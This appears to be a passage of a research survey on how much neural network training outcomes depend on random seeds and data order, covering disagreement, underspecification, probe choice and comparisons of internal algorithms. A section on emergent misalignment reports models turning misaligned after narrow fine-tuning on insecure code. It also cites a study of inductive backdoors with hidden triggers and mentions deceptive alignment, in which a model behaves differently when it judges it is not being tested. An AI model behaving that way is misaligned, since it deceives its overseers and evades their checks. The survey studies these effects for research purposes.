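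Mutlu's networks are at the opposite extreme. If both figures come from the same test pictures, the two networks in a pair shared at most about one mistake in eight. The theorem doesn't apply to them because it concerns runs that differ only by chance, and these networks were deliberately taught the digits in different orders. The high ratio suggests that the order affected which digits the networks got wrong. Confirming this would require the ratio for two networks that learned the digits in the same order from different seeds.

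Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. They add that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. These objections weaken disagreement as a substitute for measuring error, but disagreement still directly measures the spread in predictions.

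The spread in predictions matters most to people whose cases the networks disagree on. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines medical classifiers and warns that some patients receive a result that depends on the random seed, even though the models are equally accurate overall.

### Language models

Language models pretrained with different seeds also tend to have similar average scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation in loss of only about 0.008 across five seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. The same three models differed more on the grammar test included in that average, by 1.6 points.

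Averaging the predictions of several 300-million-weight models trained with different seeds gave a lower loss, which is indirect evidence that their predictions differ. Averaging identical predictions would not have changed the loss.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured the differences directly. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they compared two models p and p′ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

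KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(token) · log[ p(token) / p′(token) ]

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over pairs of models from five *PolyPythias* seeds at each of the five sizes, using 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more similar as they learned how common each token is, while still mostly ignoring the context. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly reconverged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

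The loss fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. To see how this is possible, suppose the next token is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", and one model gives "cat" a probability of 60% while another gives it 40%. Their expected losses are equal and close to the minimum, but the divergence between them is about four times the divergence of the true distribution from either model.

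Divergence also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. After training, seeds agreed closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. In a sample of individual tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.01 to 2.9, with middling values around 0.41, which is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 85% of the time. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones reconverged faster, so the differences between seeds of a frontier model are probably smaller.

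*PolyPythias* also compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions during training with its final answers. Around step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training, the chance-corrected agreement was about 0.5, the same level as between finished models from different seeds.

Differences between seeds are also weakly detectable in the text that models write. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. The models had similar benchmark scores, but a classifier trained on a million passages from each identified which model wrote a new passage 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens managed 44.5%, so most of the detectable difference was in how often the models used particular tokens. In further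 runs of up to a trillion tokens, the models became harder to distinguish as training went on. The same method identified the source 85% of the time among six public models from different developers, where chance was 17%.

### What agreement on familiar data leaves open

Jordan found that true accuracy varies little between runs of fully trained image classifiers. When the variation is this small, a developer can train once and expect another run to be about equally good. The commenter who offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" was right that results replicate in this sense. But fully trained CIFAR-10 networks still disagree on about 5% of test pictures, so similar accuracy doesn't mean the runs have learned the same function.

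Agreement on individual inputs is better evidence of a shared function. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 networks trained on a problem in number theory. Pairs of networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of test cases on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. All pairs differed by about the same amount, so there was no sign of the distinct clusters described in strand C of the 2022 list. The paper concludes that the networks compute effectively the same function, each with a few independent errors.

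The test supports that conclusion only for inputs like those it used. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) discusses an argument that comparing behaviour is an incomplete test of similarity, because two networks that match on the inputs examined may differ on others. If two classifiers gave the same answer to all 10,000 pictures in a test set of blue circles and red squares, one could be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 0.03% of further pictures from the same source, but they could still disagree about every red circle.

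## Outcomes on unfamiliar data: off-distribution generalization

Researchers measure how much training runs differ off-distribution by comparing the networks' answers to unfamiliar inputs, called probes. The result depends heavily on the choice of probes.

### Choosing the probes

For a set of probes Q, the spread between runs is the average share of probes that two runs answer differently:

spread on Q = E[ share of x in Q for which f_s(x) ≠ f_s′(x) ]

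Here f_s is the network trained with seed s. The same networks can have zero spread on one set and a large spread on another. For example, if every network classifies by colour, they all put red circles in class two. But a green circle is neither blue nor red, so half the networks may put it in class one and half in class two.

Training constrains such answers only weakly, as a very simple classifier shows. It gives each picture a score,

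score = w_colour · colour + w_shape · shape + w_green · green

and answers "class one" if the score is positive. Colour is 1 for blue, −1 for red and 0 for anything else. Shape is 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and green is 1 for green pictures and 0 otherwise. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, and no training picture is green, so w_green never moves from its random starting value. A green circle scores w_shape + w_green, so its class can depend on the initialization however long training lasts. Weight decay would shrink w_green towards zero and leave the decision to w_shape.

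No one can test every possible input. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take about 10^7,398 different forms.

### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the copies of BERT that Hubinger cited in 2022. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples varied between runs.

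On new pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and the models were either all right or all wrong on 72% of the pairs.

The probes came from HANS, a dataset for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for many ordinary sentence pairs, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

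| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Passive where the implication holds | 99% | 100% | 100% | below 0.5 points |

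A misleading passive is a pair like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Nearly every model got nearly all of these wrong, which shows that runs can behave consistently off-distribution and still perform badly. A researcher who tested only passives would have found almost no spread between runs, even though results varied greatly on pairs with swapped subjects and objects.

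McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that a run is equally likely to end in, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. They expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated as well.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on familiar data. This is a practical problem when those models behave differently on unfamiliar data.

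The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But at the predicted peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

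They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. In one example of such a conflict, other researchers found a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help on familiar pictures, so one would expect every good run to learn to use them. When a failure comes from underspecification, only some runs fail.

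The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and tested them on distorted pictures. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures, 0.3 on pictures that were too bright, 0.8 on pictures with altered contrast and 2.4 on pixelated pictures. Doing well on one distortion was at most a weak sign of doing well on another, so there was no group of generally robust seeds. Pretraining on 300 million pictures made a larger classifier much more accurate, but its accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary pictures.

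The researchers also report that the networks disagreed much more often on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The smaller classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. But their error rate also rose, from 24% to 74%, so the ratio of disagreement to error barely changed (0.66 to 0.69). The variation in accuracy between networks is stronger evidence, because on ObjectNet it was larger than randomly distributed errors would produce (p = 0.002), while on ordinary pictures it was not significantly larger (p = 0.2).

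D'Amour and colleagues tested something close to what McCoy and colleagues had expected about pretraining. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", did the same for other professions, and checked how closely the model's associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them did about equally well on familiar sentences. The reported statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in this correlation, so repeating the pretraining adds variation, but most of the variation here arose during fine-tuning.

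### Where the low variance ends

Jordan's finding that true accuracy hardly varies between runs applies to images from the same source as the training data. Jordan also tested the same 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on four other image datasets, and again subtracted the variance that independent errors would produce.

| Test pictures | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 0.034 points |
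| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times the variance on ordinary pictures. Jordan estimates that a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point. Accuracy on sketches was correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain drawings, but accuracy was almost uncorrelated between the other pairs of datasets.

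Jordan doesn't know why the variance rises, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that resembles the green circle. They analysed a simple classifier and found that its answers depend more on the initialization when inputs are unlike anything in training. Pretraining reduces this effect, presumably because fewer inputs are then entirely new.

Even the spread on sketches is far smaller than the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found for swapped subjects and objects. Changing the source of the data is therefore not enough to produce a large spread in accuracy. The BERT probes were designed to separate a shortcut from the intended rule, whereas a collection of sketches tests thousands of different features at once. Differences between runs on those features can partly cancel out in the average.

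### Two rules for the same data

Researchers can study this more precisely when they know the competing rules in advance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes 270 small networks trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string to accept was properly nested, like (()), and every string to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting brackets worked as well as checking nesting. The networks were then tested on 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. A network that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

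The researchers used 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, and for each one crossed five initializations with three data orders. All networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the probes, changing only the initialization often moved accuracy by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Changing only the data order had effects of about the same size. As in the earlier crossed experiments, the outcome could still depend mostly on the combination.

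Weight decay also affected which rule the networks followed. Every single-layer network trained with it learned to count, but 18 of the 30 trained without it followed a third rule on the probes, accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket. That rule would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, so these networks must have been doing something else there. The paper suggests that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, removing the rule would not have improved training accuracy, but weight decay would still have favored removing it.

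*Sometimes I am a Tree* shows that the spread can also depend on the data. The researchers trained language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The competing rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. The models also had to repeat some statements word for word. The researchers varied the kinds of statements to be repeated and trained 50 seeds on each mixture.

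All the models answered familiar questions perfectly. When none of the repeated statements had a clause embedded in the middle, the models from all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all the repeated statements had one, the models strongly favoured the grammatical rule. With a mixture of statements, some models learned the grammatical rule, some learned the other rule, and some learned neither.

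The variety of the statements had a similar effect. With fewer than five sentence structures, the models memorized the structures and training was stable. With at least 50, they reliably learned the grammatical rule. With 5 to 20, many runs kept changing their behaviour on the probes, so their final behaviour also depends on when training stops. The same architecture and optimizer can therefore produce nearly identical or opposite behaviour across seeds, depending on the training examples.

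### Clusters and averages

Papers often summarize repeated runs by a mean and a standard deviation. This works well if the results follow a bell curve, but it can hide separate groups. Suppose a developer won't release a model that misbehaves on more than 25% of some set of probes. Here are three imaginary recipes:

| How the misbehaviour rate varies between runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs above 25% |
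|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs at 0%, half at 20% | 10% | 10 points | None |
| 90% of runs at 6.7%, 10% at 40% | 10% | 10 points | 10% |
| A smooth decline from 0% upwards (exponential) | 10% | 10 points | 8% |

The usual summary is the same for all three, but only the first recipe always meets the developer's limit.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* gives a real example of clusters. Its stable runs ended near 0% or 100% on the probes, whatever the mixture of statements. When runs could learn either rule, the average over the stable runs would match none of them. The two groups became clear only after the researchers set aside the unstable runs, whose accuracy fell between them.

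The bracket networks fall less neatly into groups. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* concludes that rule-following is categorical rather than a matter of degree. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every probe, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and 18 followed the first-bracket rule. The other 158 fit none of these groups, though some were close to one. The evidence for categories is strongest for the single-layer networks.

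A string-by-string comparison showed that the networks in the first-bracket group gave almost identical answers. They rejected about 55% of the probes, and about 55% of the probes start with a closing bracket. Accuracy alone could wrongly suggest that these networks had half-learned the nesting rule.

The BERT models may also form clusters, even though their accuracy on the whole category of misleading word overlap ranged from 5% to 55%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that dividing the models by this accuracy gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by which valley of the loss they lie in.

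The opposite mistake can also occur, when networks that differ continuously appear to form two clusters. Suppose networks' preferences for colour over shape are normally distributed around zero (no preference) with a standard deviation of 1. Each probe adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network follows whichever cue it then favours. About 87% of the networks would follow one cue on more than 95% of the probes, although the underlying preferences have no gap. Examining the probabilities that networks assign to their answers, as the bracket study did, partly guards against this mistake.

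### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The narrow data do little to constrain the model's answers to those questions, so results might differ between seeds. Few studies have trained models with enough seeds to test this.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 12 open models, 11 of them with two seeds each. It compares the alignment scores of models fine-tuned on secure code with those of models fine-tuned on insecure code. A positive difference means that the insecure code made the model worse. Here are five of the results:

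| Model | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed | Emergent misalignment, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
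| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

"Inconsistent" means that the effect was statistically significant for only one seed, which doesn't show that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gap between seeds is 0.95, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 for that gap. The clearest sign of a real difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper classifies as showing no emergent misalignment. Its gap is 0.70, with a standard error of roughly 0.25, though with 11 models to compare, this could still be due to chance.

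Measurements can be too imprecise to compare seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% for three seeds after 375 steps on insecure code, and 0% for the original model. The interval for the first seed runs from 0% to about 15%, and the others overlap with it. All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which is consistent with 400 answers per model. If 400 answers were independent, the first interval would run only from about 3% to 7%, so the misaligned answers were probably concentrated in a few questions. In that case, adding questions would narrow the interval more than collecting more answers to the same ones.

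Other studies report too little to reveal any clusters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds for most experiments and reports only their mean. If one run in ten turned out badly, a set of three would include no bad runs 73% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. But it acknowledges that it uses only one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, so some of those differences might be due to the seed.

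*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports a clear case in which the outcome of narrow fine-tuning differed between random seeds, though it concerns a hidden trigger and not misalignment in general. Models trained with some seeds learned to apply a pattern of triggers to cases absent from training, while models trained with other seeds did not. The training loss showed no corresponding change.

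Deliberate changes to fine-tuning have had mixed results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule to reach a better-behaved solution produced no strong examples of runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results suggest that the starting model and the data matter more than the route through fine-tuning, at least for the schedules tried. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Training more seeds on the same data would not reveal this sensitivity.

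The choice of probes can also affect whether earlier training seems to have had a lasting effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies, one of which is to fine-tune the misaligned model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The treated models behaved well on standard questions, but misbehaved again when the context resembled the original bad data. One would conclude that the later training had erased the effect of the earlier training only if the probes were limited to standard questions.

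### Does low dependence require agreement on every input?

The commenter on the 2022 post thought that proving low path dependence would mean showing that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs. These results support that view, because two models that agree on one set of probes may still differ on others.

Taken literally, though, the standard is too strict to be useful. Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of one weight, and the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of familiar pictures. Their training recipe therefore fails the standard even on familiar inputs, as would almost any other. People who expect low path dependence usually accept such small differences, so they need to state a tolerance and a set of inputs on which to measure disagreement.

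For many purposes, it is enough to compare runs on the kinds of unfamiliar data that the models are expected to meet. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly calibrated on all four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that plans to use five types of camera could therefore require accuracy within two percentage points of a target on each of them. If 59 runs all met the requirement, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of further runs would fail it, provided it had enough pictures to measure each run accurately. It could also use the same tolerance in an equivalence test of a change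 to the training recipe.

The commenter's objection is much stronger when nobody knows in advance which inputs will matter. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer stays at its random initial weights. Different initializations gave indistinguishable errors on familiar data, but for any one network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error and left the others almost unaffected. A fixed set of probes would probably miss that shift, though an attacker who could study the network might find it. Deceptive alignment raises a similar problem, because the inputs that matter most are those the model classifies as real use rather than a test.

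Looking inside the networks may reduce the reliance on probes. The bracket study examined attention heads, the components that determine how much a network draws on each earlier symbol. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions, and a network needs this information to check nesting. The researchers identified these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the probes. The method missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of the probes. The heads were also not always the cause, since networks with the most common type rejected even more of the probes when the researchers forced them to attend equally to all earlier symbols.

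## Outcomes inside the network: weights, representations and algorithms

If two networks give different outputs for even one input, they must differ internally. But networks that agree on every input a researcher has tried may still work in different ways. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that when equally good networks generalize differently, it is because their internal algorithms and representations differ.

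"Same mechanism" can mean the same weights, the same representations (the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a layer), or the same algorithm. A useful comparison of weights ignores the order of the hidden units, a comparison of representations ignores which units carry a pattern, and a comparison of algorithms ignores implementation details. Researchers disagree about which details count as implementation, and their choice can determine whether training looks path dependent.

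### Weights and the order of the units

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the network's output is the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, but the network's output does not change.

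The two networks, written as lists (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂), are (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). The distance between them is √8, or about 2.8. The lists are at right angles, which is also nearly true of long lists of unrelated random numbers. The average of the two networks is (0, 0, 1, 1), which outputs zero for every x, so there is also a loss barrier between them.

A layer of 128 hidden units can be ordered in about 4 × 10^215 ways without changing the network's function. Two seeds will almost never produce the same order, so raw weight distances between runs would be large even if every run had learned the same thing in the same way.

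The usual remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before comparing them. A large network has too many possible orders to try them all, so the matching is approximate. The remaining distance may be too high, because a better match might exist.

### Representations and what a similarity score misses

To compare representations, a researcher shows both networks the same inputs and records the activity of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting the average from every column, one can compute a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form it is

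CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and reordering the units leaves it unchanged, so the two networks above score 1. Kwok and colleagues used a version expressed as an angle in their perturbation study.

Suppose two classifiers have identical hidden layers, with one unit for colour and one for shape. One network's output depends only on the colour unit, and the other's only on the shape unit. CKA between the hidden layers is 1, yet the networks classify every red circle differently.

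The score can also be too low. For example, we could give one network a third unit that responds to brightness twice as strongly as the other two respond to colour and shape, but has no effect on the output. If the three features vary independently across the test pictures, CKA would fall to 1/3, although the network's answers would not change. This happens because CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most, whether or not they affect the output.

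The choice of inputs matters as much when comparing representations as it does when comparing behaviour. If every test picture is a blue circle or a red square, a layer that encodes only colour and a layer that encodes only shape have a CKA of 1. If colour and shape vary independently across the pictures, their CKA is 0.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) doubt that such scores measure what researchers want, partly because networks may learn similar features in different ways, and they compare algorithms instead.

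### Two ways to add on a circle

An algorithm here means a step-by-step description of how a network gets from its input to its output. To test the description, researchers remove the internal quantities that should be essential if it is correct and check that performance drops sharply. They then remove everything else instead and check that performance is preserved.

Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock with 59 hours, which gives only 3,481 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is called the frequency.

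Zhong and colleagues describe two procedures that start from this circle. The one they call the Clock adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, and that is the position of 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. These require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

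cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct.

The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 again. This works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Doubling the angle requires only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary hidden units can compute absolute values easily. The score is

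|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when a and b are opposite each other. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

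Zhong and colleagues tested these descriptions on two small transformers, one with normal attention, which can do the multiplication that the Clock needs, and one with attention fixed at a constant. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the reduced network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The accuracy of the network with normal attention did not depend on a − b.

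They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. Weak attention mostly led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention strength.

The strength of attention still differs at the end of training, so this mostly shows dependence on the recipe, not path dependence. The seed probably matters most near the transition.

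The two procedures also cover only some of the solutions. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The others used lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly did not analyse.

### What changes with the seed

Chughtai and colleagues studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must predict which of the 120 possible rearrangements results from doing one after the other.

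The proposed algorithm turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. Several families of matrices would work, and a network can use one or more of them. In modular addition, choosing a family amounts to choosing a frequency.

Their interventions support the description. In the network they studied most closely, removing the product matrix for one family raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. Replacing the relevant hidden activity with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%, as expected if the rest of that activity was noise.

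Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks from 50 random seeds on the same task. Both the families a network used and the number of families varied from seed to seed. Some families were common, and one never appeared. The simplest family usually came first, but the order varied between runs. They call this "weak universality", meaning that networks share general principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features. They found evidence against "strong universality", in which similar training would always produce the same features and circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job).

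*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small transformer pretrained with six different seeds. It identifies a different small set of attention heads for the same task in each seed. Removing those heads almost destroyed performance on the task, while removing randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. Some of the variation could be due to how the heads are ordered, since heads within a layer are interchangeable. But one seed relied on the first layer and another on late layers, which reordering heads within a layer cannot explain.

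### One algorithm or several?

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

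In the trained networks, neurons with a given frequency respond when the answer is in a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave only one. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

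Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and analysed the neurons of each frequency as a group. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed the disc expected of a Pizza. They found the same similarity between the two architectures in hundreds of newly trained networks. They also prove that the Clock cannot appear in the first layer if each neuron there adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and certain symmetry conditions hold.

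This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin the computation in the same way. But the comparison concerns the overall shape of the representations, so it could miss finer differences. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the two inputs' coordinates. The similarity was 99% in their Pizza network and 33% in their Clock network. A difference that large could matter for some purposes, even if both networks use the same general method.

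The question isn't settled. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), from July, still describes the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms.

The verdict on path dependence therefore changes with the level of description:

| Networks count as alike if they share | Are networks that differ only in their seed alike? |
|---|---|
| Every weight, unit by unit | Almost never |
| The same frequencies or matrix families | Often not, according to Chughtai and colleagues |
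| The Clock or the Pizza | Probably, if they use circles and are far from the transition that Zhong and colleagues found |
| The approximate remainder algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The right level depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to use a map of an old network to remove a circuit from a new one needs the two networks to match in detail. Someone who only wants to predict the general kind of solution can use the bottom row.

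The table also assumes that the network has learned a general solution, but whether it does can depend on chance too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports that changing the order in which the computer adds numbers, or the device used for training, can determine whether a network trained from a particular seed groks the task, although the average success rate did not detectably change.

### Mechanisms and generalization

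In modular addition, all possible inputs are known, so two algorithms that answer every one correctly behave identically. Most tasks also have unfamiliar inputs, on which different algorithms can give different answers.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for such a link in the 100 copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues. They measured the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two models' weights, using only familiar sentence pairs. This measure separated the models into the two groups mentioned earlier. Models in the larger group tended to use shortcuts that require some awareness of sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. The barriers measured on familiar data therefore helped predict how the models behaved on unfamiliar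 data.

Models trained to recognize paraphrases formed similar groups. Some models near the boundary moved to the better-generalizing group later in training, while models well inside either group became more settled in it. This resembles strand D of the 2022 list, in which runs join a cluster early and stay there.

Reordering hidden units probably doesn't explain the barriers, because when Juneja and colleagues tried to match the units within each attention head, the best match they found was the original order. They did not intervene on the models' internal parts, so their results show that the groups use different strategies but not how the networks carry them out. The groups also differed in accuracy on familiar pairs, and generalization changed gradually near the boundary between them.

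*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2022) defines a network's mechanisms by how the network responds to changes in its input. Two networks have similar mechanisms if the same kinds of change leave their loss unaffected. Mechanisms in this sense are closer to off-distribution behaviour than to internal algorithms. A perfect Clock network and a perfect Pizza network would have the same mechanism by this definition.

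Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the correct class. Networks trained with and without the box relied on different features. Curved paths of low loss connected them, but straight ones did not, even after reordering the units. The researchers conjecture that if two good networks lack a straight low-loss connection, after allowing for symmetries such as unit order, they have different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network and support it with experiments on larger ones. Networks with different mechanisms can still sometimes have a straight connection.

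In their perturbation study, Kwok and colleagues still found barriers after matching the units. The conjecture then implies that changing a single initial weight can give a network a different mechanism. The barriers could also have remained because the matching missed a better ordering of the units.

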